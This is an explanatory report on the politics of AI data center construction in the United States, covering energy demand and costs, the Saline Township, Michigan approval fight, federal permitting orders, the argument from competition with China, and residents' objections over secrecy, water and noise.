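# Data center construction as a political issue in US AI policy, and why coordination over it is hard

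## What is being built, who decides, and what a collective action problem is

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software, including the software used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. In the mid-2020s, the largest technology companies began building data centers for AI across the United States at a size and speed that made an obscure kind of commercial property a national political issue. The dispute crosses party lines. Federal officials and much of the industry want to build fast, mainly to stay ahead of China. Many residents near the proposed sites want to reject them. Others would accept construction if the companies paid the full cost of the electricity they need, and a smaller group wants to pause construction to slow AI until governments can control the technology.

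### The buildings and the money

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the largest sites through satellite images and permits, counts a group of buildings as one AI data center if they stand close together (within about 10 kilometers, as a rule of thumb), share an owner or operator, and run chips specialized for AI. The industry calls very large data centers "hyperscale". *The Political Backlash to Data Centers* (Rinehart, 2026) gives the common definition of hyperscale as at least 5,000 servers, 10,000 square feet, and 100 megawatts (MW) of power draw.

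The newest sites are far beyond that threshold. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, at the top of its list. The site's computers can draw 1,246 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch, but that figure measures actual use rather than capacity. Cooling and other overhead add 20–50% to what the computers need, while idle time and maintenance keep average consumption at 60–80% of capacity. Colossus 2 would therefore average roughly 900 to 1,500 MW, which is still more than San Diego. Epoch's figures are estimates, and about one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

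The 99 sites on Epoch's list, most of them American, have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts (GW), nearly twice New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. Larger sites are coming. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, for example, should reach about 2.26 GW in 2028.

Older data centers are much smaller, which is easy to miss in national totals. *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 terawatts of electricity* (Downing, 2026) reports a Harvard-led estimate that these sites used about 82 terawatt-hours in a year, more than 80% of Michigan's consumption. The average is roughly 23 MW per site, so people evidently use the word "hyperscale" for places well under 100 MW. All US data centers together used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, and *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection of 325 to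 580 terawatt-hours by 2028. That range is so wide that it is hard to decide how many power plants to build.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power: $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for land, labor, the building, and electrical and cooling equipment. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The full-year figure is nearly three times the level of two years before (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). With SpaceX included, the total is as much as $828 billion, compared with roughly $1 trillion for the whole US defense budget (Quiroz-Gutierrez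 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

These are company-wide totals, and if Epoch's ratio holds, most of the data center money goes to chips. But four of the five companies, all except Microsoft, spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. A company in that position wants its buildings to start earning soon, so it has good reason to favor places that approve projects quickly.

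### One project and its approvals

Authority over data centers in the United States is split among local governments, states, the regional grid operators that run the transmission system and wholesale power markets, and federal bodies. The most important federal body for electricity is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

| Body | What it decides | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
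|---|---|---|---|
| Town or county | Zoning, site plans, local tax abatements | Building on a given site, unless a court overrules it | The same project in the next township |
| State legislature and governor | State tax breaks, statewide rules on construction | Whole classes of project within the state | Projects across the state line |
| State utility commission | Retail electricity rates and contract terms | A power contract that shifts costs onto other customers | Construction as such |
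| Utility and grid operator | Technical terms and timing of the grid connection | A connection the grid cannot safely carry, until someone pays for upgrades | A project that meets the technical terms |
| FERC | Rules for interstate transmission and wholesale power | Transmission charges and market rules it finds unreasonable | A local zoning approval |
| Federal permitting agencies | Use of federal land; some effects on air, water and wetlands | The particular works that need their permit | Projects on private land that need no federal permit |

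One example is Saline Township, a farming community of 2,277 people south of Ann Arbor, Michigan. The developer Related Digital is building a data center there for Oracle, a software and cloud computing company, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its contracted electricity demand is 1,383 MW, more than the 1,150 MW that Michigan's newest gas-fired power plant can produce.

The site was farmland, so the project first needed rezoning. On September 10, 2025, the Saline township board rejected the rezoning 4–1. Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later, alleging "exclusionary zoning." Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court* explains that a Michigan township may break the law if its rules include a category for a legitimate use, such as industry, but assign no land to it. Saline had an industrial category but no industrial land.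 The township's lawyers expected the landowners to add a claim for damages, and one resident told Planet Detroit (2025) that the lawyers had frightened the board with a $50 million judgment against a community in northern Michigan. The board voted 4–1 to settle.

The settlement was a consent judgment, an agreement that a court enforces as its own order. Related Digital promised one-time payments totaling $14 million: $8 million for area fire services, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for community projects. It also agreed to a noise limit of 55 decibels, a ban on using water for cooling, and a fund to pay for dismantling the facility. The company expects to bring in at least $1.6 million a year for the township and $8 million a year for schools. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, called the deal "the lesser of two evils".

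Residents kept trying to stop the project. In January 2026 the board updated its zoning map to match the judgment, which blocked a referendum on the project, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote* (2026). Related Digital held that the vote changed nothing, since the court had already approved the use. A county judge later turned down a neighbor who wanted to intervene in the settlement, as Planet Detroit reported. A township can therefore refuse a project only to the extent that state zoning law allows and it can afford lawyers. Lucas thought Saline was unusually exposed because it had no industrial areas, and that other communities might have more room to resist. About a year later, in Van Buren Township near the Detroit airport, the planning commission approved the site plan for a 1 GW Google facility. *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s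 second hyperscale data center* (House, 2026) described this approval as the last major permitting hurdle. The local vote there came near the end of the process, when a refusal would have hurt the company more than an earlier one.

Taxes are a separate local decision. In Saline Township, work had already begun when Oracle sought a 12-year abatement in July 2026 on a project that it now expected to cost more than $43 billion (Braddock 2026, *Saline Township to vote on 12-year tax break*). The trustees unanimously approved the abatement but capped it at the original project cost of $4.8 billion (Lee 2026, *Saline Township board approves Oracle tax abatement*). Refusing would have made the data center more expensive for Oracle but probably would not have stopped it. State legislatures decide on state tax breaks, which also affect a project's cost and are one factor in a company's choice of state.

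(The published costs of this one project vary wildly. Early reports said $7 billion, and Obando (2026), in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*, gave the figure in that title. Epoch's cost ratios suggest a reason: for a site of this size, $16 billion is about right for everything except the computers, and $43 billion is about right with the computers included.)

To supply the data center with electricity, DTE Electric, the local utility, needed state approval for two special contracts, one for power and one for battery storage. The Michigan Public Service Commission approved them on December 18, 2025, on conditions described in its *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025). The contract runs for at least 19 years, while DTE's standard tariff for large customers requires five. Oracle's subsidiary must pay for at least 80% of the power it reserves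 even if it uses less, and if it closes early it owes up to ten years of those minimum payments. It must also pay, over 15 years, for batteries equal to its full demand. DTE must absorb any costs it fails to recover from the data center. In a power emergency, DTE has to cut off the data center before its other customers.

These terms are strict, and the commission could have withheld approval of the contracts if DTE had refused them. But the commission said that Michigan law gives it no say over where a data center goes, whether anyone builds it, or how much water it uses. Many of the people who wrote to the commission cared about those things, and they also objected to the procedure. The commission decided *ex parte*, meaning on the utility's application and without a trial-like hearing in which opponents could question witnesses, because it found that the contracts would not raise other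 customers' rates. Attorney General Dana Nessel protested in *AG Nessel on the MPSC Approving DTE's Application* (2025) that the commission had done this after more than 5,500 public comments and bipartisan requests to slow down. When Nessel asked for a rehearing, the commission replied in March 2026 that she lacked standing to request one and had in any case identified no error, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC goes big on batteries* (2026).

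A data center can have a signed contract and still need more power than the wires can carry. Mughees and colleagues point out that a region with plenty of generation may have little spare capacity where a campus would connect, because the limit there depends on nearby lines, transformers and equipment. Engineers must also plan for data centers suddenly disconnecting. In July 2026, a fault on one transmission line in Northern Virginia caused more than 3 GW of data center load to drop off the grid, the largest such event on record, and voltage rose across the region until operators brought it back under control. Northern Virginia is in the territory of PJM, the largest grid operator, which covers 13 states and Washington, D.C. Michigan's main grid operator is the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO). The Michigan commission told DTE to use MISO's figures to calculate how much extra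 generating capacity it would have to hold because of the Saline project. FERC oversees the wholesale markets and interstate lines, but the extent of its authority over connecting large customers is in dispute.

Federal permits mattered least at Saline, which stands on private farmland. But the project did need a permit for its effects on wetlands, a stream and a floodplain, and a hearing on that permit took place on the same day as the electricity decision (Mathews 2025, *MPSC Approves DTE’s Application To Service Saline Data Center*). Michigan is one of the few states that handle most such permits under the federal Clean Water Act themselves; in most of the country the Army Corps of Engineers does it. In July 2026, with construction under way, the project needed a further permit involving the Saline River (Braddock 2026, *Saline River at center of permit request tied to Oracle*). These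 agencies can refuse to let a developer fill a wetland, and so force a redesign, but they do not consider whether the township wants the data center.

### From courtship to backlash

For years states competed to attract data centers. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) describes how affordable wholesale power, good fiber-optic lines and state tax incentives drew the industry to places such as Northern Virginia, Dallas and Phoenix. Governors J.B. Pritzker of Illinois and Wes Moore of Maryland offered tax breaks and easier permits. In 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, threw out the town council after it approved an Amazon project. *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) places this vote near the start of the backlash against data centers. The research firm Data Center Watch counted 20 projects, worth $98 billion, that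 local resistance blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025 alone.

In July 2025, by contrast, President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which told federal agencies to speed up permits for data centers and open federal land to them. That November, Democrats who campaigned largely on utility costs won two seats on Georgia's utility commission. By April 2026, Pritzker and Moore had retreated, legislators in at least six states had proposed temporary bans, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill for a national one. The White House responded with a nonbinding compact in which Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to pay in full for the new power plants and transmission lines their data centers need.

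The compact did not calm the dispute. In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, and in August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas announced one too, while Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, once an enthusiast, signed an order limiting construction. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the Senate Republicans' campaign arm wrote to AI companies that summer to warn that Senator Jon Husted of Ohio could lose his seat over the issue. By the election on November 3, 2026, data centers had become a campaign issue from Michigan to Georgia.

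### Four kinds of collective action problem

Because so many separate bodies make decisions, each may act sensibly and the country may still end up with a result few of them wanted. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves the group worse off than an agreement would. Four forms come up in the data center dispute, and they would require different solutions.

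In a *bidding war*, rivals compete for a single prize and give away most of its value to win it. Suppose two pizza shops want a school's lunch order. Either could fill it for $300, and the school would pay up to $500. Each undercuts the other until the price is barely above $300, so the winner earns almost nothing and the school saves nearly $200. The shops would have done better to hold out together for a higher price.

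*Free riding* means benefiting from something without contributing to it. Suppose five housemates share a kitchen. An evening of cleaning takes $10 worth of effort and is worth $4 to each of the five, or $20 in all. The group gains if somebody cleans, but the cleaner loses $6, so everyone waits for someone else. Promises do not help much, because each housemate is better off skipping a turn whatever the others do. Getting the kitchen cleaned takes a rule with a penalty, or a way to charge those who benefit.

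A *conditional promise* is one that people will keep only if others keep it. For example, two bakers in a village would both like to close on Sundays. Neither will close alone and lose customers to the other, but each would happily close if sure that the other would too. Neither baker wants to cheat, but each needs assurance that the other will close, and seeing the other's shutters down across the street may be enough.

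The last form is the *project that benefits many but that each possible host refuses*. For example, a town of 100 streets needs a bus depot, which would be worth $1,000 a year to each street but would cause $20,000 a year in noise and traffic on the street that hosts it. The town would gain $80,000 a year overall, yet the residents of every street vote against hosting the depot. The other 99 streets could easily afford to compensate the host street if someone had the authority to collect the money and the host street's residents trusted that they would be paid.

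Both sides of the data center dispute say there is a collective action problem, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. Critics of the building boom argue that towns and states compete for the same few companies and offer more than they would if they negotiated together, so too much gets built on bad terms. Tran's observation that tax abatements often cancel part or all of a host's revenue gains supports them. Supporters of construction argue that the whole country benefits from AI while one township gets the noise and loses the farmland, so each township refuses and too little gets built. Zweifel-Keegan calls this "the sacrificial lamb problem", a term from a book about power lines in Minnesota, but uses it to explain why residents resist and does not conclude that anyone should overrule them.

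Saline fits parts of both stories. The board first refused, as in the second story. It then gave in, for one-time payments worth 0.2% of a project then priced at $7 billion. That looks like the weak bargaining in the first story, except that the pressure came from a lawsuit rather than a rival township. Whether local decisions produce too many or too few data centers for the country as a whole depends on spillovers, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside the place or firm making the decision. Local bargains will approve too many if an additional data center mostly harms outsiders, through higher power bills or the dangers of AI itself, while local refusals will leave too few if it mostly helps them. Both can happen at once, with too much construction in townships that cannot afford to fight a lawsuit and too little in places where the grid has spare capacity.

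## The case for building fast: national competitiveness

People who want to build data centers fast think the most important spillover is a stronger position for the whole country against China.

### The argument, step by step

The argument starts from the claim that AI will decide much of a country's military and economic strength. The White House summary of *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's July 2025 strategy, opens by describing a "race to achieve global dominance" that would bring the winner prosperity and security. Salo (2026), an energy consultant, gives a military example in *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge*, an article for the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank. She imagines that by 2030 an adversary's AI could redirect an entire supply chain in hours while American forces wait for computing power delayed by permit fights.

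The next step in the argument is that compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models, determines who leads. More chips allow a developer to train larger models and run more copies of them. Salo therefore thinks the United States could lose to China even if its engineers stay ahead. But an American company could put its chips in a Persian Gulf state, so the case for building in the United States needs further reasons. President Biden gave the usual ones in a January 2025 order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025): domestic construction helps keep powerful systems away from adversaries and avoids dependence on other countries' infrastructure.

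Supporters argue that power and permits, more than money or talent, now limit compute. According to the Action Plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in full, American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid, and American permitting rules make it "almost impossible" to build at the necessary speed. The history is imprecise, since US electricity generation roughly doubled between the mid-1970s and the mid-2000s and only then went flat. "Almost impossible" must also mean slower than the companies want, because they are building a great deal.

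The last premise is that local refusals add up. One township's refusal barely changes the national total, so each can refuse without feeling that it has harmed the country, but if enough refuse, the country runs short of data centers. Salo reports that developers delayed or canceled 75 major projects, worth more than $130 billion, amid organized local opposition in the first three months of 2026. By Epoch AI's cost ratios, $130 billion would buy about 3 GW of data centers if the prices include the computers, and about 9 GW if they do not. The 99 large sites Epoch tracks total 20.4 GW, so even the lower figure would be a serious loss.

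But a delayed or canceled project is not necessarily lost to the country. A delayed project may still go ahead, and a developer can take a canceled one to another county. The national loss is whatever never gets built anywhere, plus the harm from delay, and a count of delays and cancellations does not measure that. The premise is stronger as a forecast, because developers can move projects only while most places still allow them. After New York imposed its moratorium, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, that developers now had to assume a moratorium could happen anywhere, and that the industry feared the precedent more than the loss of New York.

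Some supporters add that a pause could do permanent damage. In the Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026), Alex Pfeiffer, a former White House communications official under Trump, compares data centers with nuclear power. American utilities ordered more than 40 reactors in 1974, but by 1978 the orders had stopped. Suppliers and skilled workers left the industry over the next three decades, and when the country tried again, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the project ran years late and billions of dollars over budget. China has 61 reactors in operation and 39 under construction. The point about lost skills is a good one, but it would apply to a data center ban that lasted decades, and New York's moratorium is for one year. It is also less clear that protesters did the damage. On Pfeiffer's own dates, orders stopped before the 1979 accident at Three Mile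 Island, and the protest group he describes failed to stop the plant it was fighting. High costs and slower growth in electricity demand were major reasons for the decline.

Supporters conclude from these premises that the federal government should make data centers easier to build. That could mean removing federal obstacles or overruling the towns and states that refuse them. The last premise, about local refusals, points toward overruling, but nearly everything the federal government has done so far has been to remove federal obstacles.

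### Who holds this view, and where they differ

Some Democrats share this view, and it predates the Trump administration's policy. The Biden White House called AI infrastructure "a national security imperative" in *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, a Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, told Long and Webb that a blanket moratorium would hand AI over to China. R Street, a free-market think tank, backed the Trump administration in *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* (R Street).

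The large AI companies mostly agree. When the Action Plan came out, the White House collected endorsements in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), including one from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which was "encouraged" by the focus on accelerating AI infrastructure. In *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* (2026), OpenAI says that more computing capacity in the United States would lower the cost of AI and keep the country at the forefront. These companies would gain from faster permits whether or not the argument about China is sound.

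The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) has a more practical reason to support the boom. Pfeiffer quotes the union as saying that it is creating a "new generation of IBEW jobs". Some governments are also willing to host data centers. In Box Elder County, Utah, commissioners approved Stratos, a project on 40,000 acres of ranchland, at a meeting where one of them told the crowd to "grow up".

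Supporters disagree about how much say host communities should have. OpenAI wants them to have a clear say. The Senate Republicans' campaign committee went further in the August 2026 memo that warned of losses in Ohio. AsiaOne's *Trump keeps embracing data centres even as they become toxic* (2026) reports that the memo suggested voters might prefer a candidate who wants data centers only where a community has approved them in a local vote and the companies pay for their own power and water. A politician who promises this accepts that a town may refuse a data center for its own reasons, even if building it would serve the national interest.

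They also disagree about building abroad. The Action Plan recommends exporting American AI to allies as a complete package, including hardware, so that they do not turn to China. In November 2026, Trump said he would put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside*). He gave no details and said he had not yet discussed the tax with his staff. The two policies could coexist if allies bought American chips and built the data centers themselves, but they would fit together badly if allies wanted Microsoft or Google to build them.

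### What federal policy can reach

On July 23, 2025, the day it released the Action Plan, the administration issued Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The order directs agencies to carry out several of the plan's recommendations.

The order covers AI data centers only if they need more than 100 MW of new power. It also covers the things these data centers depend on, such as transmission lines, gas pipelines, power plant equipment and chips. A project qualifies for the order's benefits if it adds more than 100 MW of load, if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if it protects national security, or if any of four cabinet secretaries designates it. Covered data centers already meet the 100 MW threshold, so the other criteria matter mainly for supporting projects such as transmission lines and turbine factories.

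Qualifying projects get help of several kinds:

- **Environmental review.** The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) makes federal agencies study the effects of major actions before they take them. The order asks for new "categorical exclusions", which let an agency skip the detailed study for types of action that normally do little harm.
- **Scheduling.** Projects can enter FAST-41, a process from a 2015 law that puts federal permits on a public timetable.
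- **Water and wildlife.** The Army Corps of Engineers must consider a standard nationwide permit for data center work in wetlands and streams. Agencies must also consult on endangered species for ten years of typical construction at once, instead of project by project.
- **Money.** The Commerce Department is to offer support that could include loans, grants and tax incentives. If federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies presume that it does not trigger a NEPA review.
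- **Land.** The Interior, Energy and Defense departments are to find sites and make them available to developers.

Many of these steps require agencies to rewrite regulations first. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond warned clients in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* that rewriting them takes a long time and is likely to bring lawsuits.

The larger limit is that the order changes only federal rules, and zoning is local. The Saline Township project in Michigan was easily big enough to qualify, but the order could have done little for it because the township and the state controlled the decisions that mattered. Even a new Army Corps permit for wetlands would not have applied there. The Action Plan recommends steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI regulations, but that recommendation concerns laws about AI itself and gives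 a town no reason to rezone land for a data center.

The Ohio votes of November 2026 also show the limit of the federal fast track, which doesn't help a developer without a site. Gioino (2026), in *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*, reports that voters in Sunbury banned data centers over 25 MW by 79% to 21%, after Amazon proposed a $2 billion campus there. In Hubbard, a ban won 76% of the vote, and the mayor has since said that a proposed 300 MW project, which is big enough for the fast track, is dead.

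Local zoning generally does not bind the federal government on its own land, which is partly why officials have used federal sites for data centers. SEJ's news summary *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) describes the aim as both speeding up AI and overcoming local opposition. The biggest example is a $100 billion campus at a former uranium enrichment site in Paducah, Kentucky (Tamborrino, *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, July 2026). In July 2026, the government also chose a contractor, Amentum, to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River nuclear complex in South Carolina. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) puts the planned on-site generation at 2 GW, which would make the site one of the largest in the country.

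The federal government may offer more land for data centers. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump orders BLM to find public land for data centers* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the public land in the West, asked its state directors for lists of suitable sites. But a site also needs power lines or fuel, fiber-optic cable and an agency that wants to go ahead. *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (Pounds, 2026) reports that the Energy Department promoted two sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in October 2025, asked developers for proposals, and then declined to accept them as it turned to Kentucky and Ohio. A few enormous campuses on old nuclear sites could add a lot of compute, but companies would still need local approval for hundreds of private sites.

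The offer of federal land began under Biden. His January 2025 order asked the Defense and Energy departments to find at least three sites each, if possible, for leading AI developers to lease, with permits in place by the end of 2025 and data centers running by the end of 2027. Trump's order revoked Biden's but kept the security rationale, the federal land and the push for faster permits.

The conditions for building changed between Biden and Trump. Biden wanted new clean power to match the new demand, high labor standards, and sites near communities that sought to host AI infrastructure. He also wanted companies to finance the power plants and consumers' energy costs not to rise. Trump's order has none of these requirements, and the energy sources it lists are gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other plants that can run around the clock. The demand that companies pay for power returned in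 March 2026 as a voluntary pledge.

### What the host gets

A township that cares little about competing with China may still want the money a data center brings. When speaking to towns, Trump has made this economic argument more often than the geopolitical one. In August 2026 he said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a data center, because the jobs and taxes were both "enormous".

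Data centers create large numbers of jobs mainly during construction. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) estimates that the Kentucky campus will create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. At a cost of $100 billion, that is about $167 million per permanent job. In Festus, Missouri, where council members lost their seats after approving a data center, the project promised 150 jobs. Salo credits the sector with 60,000 new jobs in Tennessee. That equals the permanent staff of 100 Kentucky campuses, so the figure must include many construction, supply or indirect jobs.

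Temporary construction work matters more to an electricians' union than to a township. The union covers a wide area, so its members can move from site to site and have steady work through a long boom, but they leave the township once its one site is finished.

The case for hosting a data center is better on taxes. A data center adds a lot of taxable property and, because it employs few people, very few children to local schools. Supporters often cite Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. The county's revenue depends heavily on taxing the computers as well as the buildings. By Epoch's ratios, computers make up about two-thirds of the cost of a new AI data center, so a place that exempts them gives up most of the tax base.

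Related Digital's estimate of Saline Township's yearly revenue from the data center works out to about $700 per resident, excluding money for schools. That is a substantial sum for a small farming community, but the estimate is the developer's own, and Oracle has since won a partial tax abatement.

These benefits can persuade a town only if it believes they will arrive and outweigh the costs, and the federal program does nothing to improve what towns are offered. The financial support in Trump's order goes to projects rather than to the towns that host them. If the whole country gains from a data center, as the competitiveness argument holds, the country could afford to pay the host town. The federal government has mostly left that payment to developers.

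### The response to the moratoriums and the election

When New York announced its moratorium, most Republicans in Congress answered with the voluntary pledge on power costs. Trump instead attacked opponents of data centers. On August 31 he wrote that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor", and that China "could not be happier", according to ABC News' *'Let Data Reign'* (2026). He had already called the pause in Texas a mistake, though he added that he was "not taking positions" and that other communities wanted the projects.

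Vice President JD Vance was more conciliatory the same day. He attributed "probably 99%" of the backlash to places where a data center means higher utility bills, and said that companies should build power plants and put electricity back into the grid. That explanation suits the administration, which is already trying to make private power plants easier to build. But cheaper electricity would not have satisfied the people protesting Stratos, the Utah project. Its developers plan to generate all their own power from gas and never connect to the local grid, and more than 3,700 people still filed protests with the state's water rights office. Pfeiffer takes those protests as a sign of hysteria, but they could equally be a sign that people in a dry valley care about water.

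Salo offers another explanation, that China, Russia and Iran are stirring up American opposition to data centers. But she accepts that residents have legitimate worries about bills, water, noise and tax breaks, and those worries alone explain much of the opposition. In one poll that Gioino cites, more than 70% of Americans said they would oppose a data center near them. Salo thinks the country could lose the AI race over this opposition, but she proposes only better persuasion and more visible local benefits.

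The midterm elections made the problem larger. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures to restrict construction, in 10 states, and a Bloomberg headline that only one town voted in favor of data centers. Democrats took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. According to Data Center Watch, a research firm cited in ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), 32 of the 34 winning governors support stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 support bans or moratoriums. Data centers were not among the top issues for most voters, so they probably did not decide many of these races, but the winners still made promises about them.

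The industry quickly moved toward better terms. Two days after the vote, OpenAI promised to pay for the electricity and grid equipment its campuses need, and to post financial guarantees before major spending begins so that other customers do not pay for a project that fails. OpenAI told Gioino that it had been working on the promises for months. They cover campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, so they seem to exclude places like Saline, where another company is the developer. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, conceded that developers had to keep building trust, but warned that state moratoriums could cost host communities tax revenue and company payments.

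Trump conceded less on November 20, when he told towns to "make the deal" because the companies have "plenty of money", and made his threat to tax data centers abroad. The threat is aimed at a real weakness in the argument for building at home, which is that companies can leave. But it would not produce any sites in the United States. It could also let the American towns still willing to host a data center ask for more, because companies that cannot cheaply build abroad would have fewer alternatives.

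## The case for local refusal

Many residents near proposed data center sites do not want a deal, although Trump assumed that towns did when he told them to "make the deal". These residents argue that the people who will live beside a data center should decide whether it is built, and that a national benefit does not oblige one township to give up its farmland and quiet. Someone can hold this view while accepting that AI is useful and that China is a serious rival.

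Opposition of this kind upsets the usual bargaining between companies and towns. Miklian (2026) notes in *Data Center Constructions in the United States* that a company normally gains leverage by threatening to build elsewhere. The threat works on officials who want the tax revenue, but not on residents who want the company gone. In Saline Township the developer and the landowners got their way with a lawsuit instead.

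### Decisions that residents hear of late

Opponents object to how towns approve data centers as well as to the buildings themselves. In September 2025 the council of Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo, rezoned 320 acres of farmland for a multibillion-dollar data center. Michael Swartz, a software developer who has lived there for nearly 20 years, says in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) that residents learned of the project only about three weeks before construction began. The mayor had signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer, Applied Digital, in July.

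Applied Digital replied that it holds town halls, public forums and one-on-one meetings well beyond what the law requires. Both accounts could be accurate. Residents can ask questions at a meeting held after the company has picked its site and settled terms with officials, but refusing the project is much harder by then.

Short notice seems to be common. Miklian searched for early local news coverage in 191 counties where a first data center project appeared between January 2025 and August 2026. In 15 of them, reporters had given the date of an upcoming hearing, vote or meeting, and the median notice was 12 days. Residents had a better chance of hearing about a project where more journalists worked. By the month a project became public, local or regional reporters had covered it in 60% of counties with at least three news outlets and 40% of counties with fewer.

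Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used an AI model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centers and the 102,328 comments on them. Secretive or disputed siting made up 34.2% of the opposing arguments, second only to the use of water, power and other resources at 42.8%. Posts against data centers outnumbered posts in favor by 2.6 to 1. But Reddit users are not a representative sample of the public, and the researchers counted any post that voiced concern about resources, or reported the rejection of a project, as opposition. This inflates the ratio and probably the share for resources, but not obviously the share for siting.

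Better terms would not answer this complaint, though earlier notice might. Swartz's group, Voices of Harwood, proposed that large projects get an independent technical review and a public hearing before the city approves them. It did not try to ban data centers.

### Which fears hold up

In April 2026 Gallup asked opponents of local data centers to say in their own words why they objected. Half mentioned heavy use of resources, with 18% naming water and 18% naming energy, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned traffic, crowding or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Vice President Vance's claim that bills explain "probably 99%" of the backlash therefore looks far too high, even if data centers do raise bills.

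Many data centers cool their computers by evaporating water, which removes it from the local supply. The best-documented case is The Dalles, an Oregon town of about 16,000 people where Google runs several data centers. The city went to court to keep Google's water use from *The Oregonian* newspaper, then gave up and released the figures in December 2022. Google used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of all the water used in the city, and its use had almost tripled in five years.

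A data center can take a large share of a small town's water, but data centers' direct share of the national supply is small. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that all American data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, roughly a tenth of one percent of what public water systems supply.

Newer designs often use far less water. Closed-loop cooling recirculates the same liquid past the computers, and fans or chillers release the heat into the air, so the system needs little more water once filled. Saline's settlement bans the use of water for cooling, so fears that cooling its data center would empty nearby wells are overstated. But a developer may call a design "closed-loop" because of the pipes inside the building, even if a cooling tower outside still evaporates water. A contractual limit in gallons protects a town better than the label does. Cooling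 with air also takes more electricity, and power plants use water. The Berkeley laboratory put data centers' indirect water use at about 211 billion gallons in 2023, twelve times the direct figure, though much of it occurs far from the data centers.

In 2022, residents of Great Oak, a neighborhood near Manassas, Virginia, began to complain of a constant hum from the cooling fans at Amazon data centers a few hundred feet away. Some said it kept them awake. Amazon fitted the fans with sound-dampening shrouds. Such cases are hard to settle with an ordinary noise limit because the usual decibel scale gives little weight to low-pitched sound, so a site can comply while people in nearby bedrooms still hear it all night.

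Swartz worried about an elementary school within a mile or so of the Harwood site, but the noise would probably be much weaker at that distance. Outdoors, sound from a compact source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If a data center produced 55 decibels at 500 feet (the limit in Saline's settlement is also 55), the level a mile away would be about 35 decibels, which is quieter than most libraries. The real level could be higher, because a campus has hundreds of fans spread over a large area and sound carries farther on cold, still nights. Even so, the fear seems overstated for the school, though reasonable for people living next to the fence.

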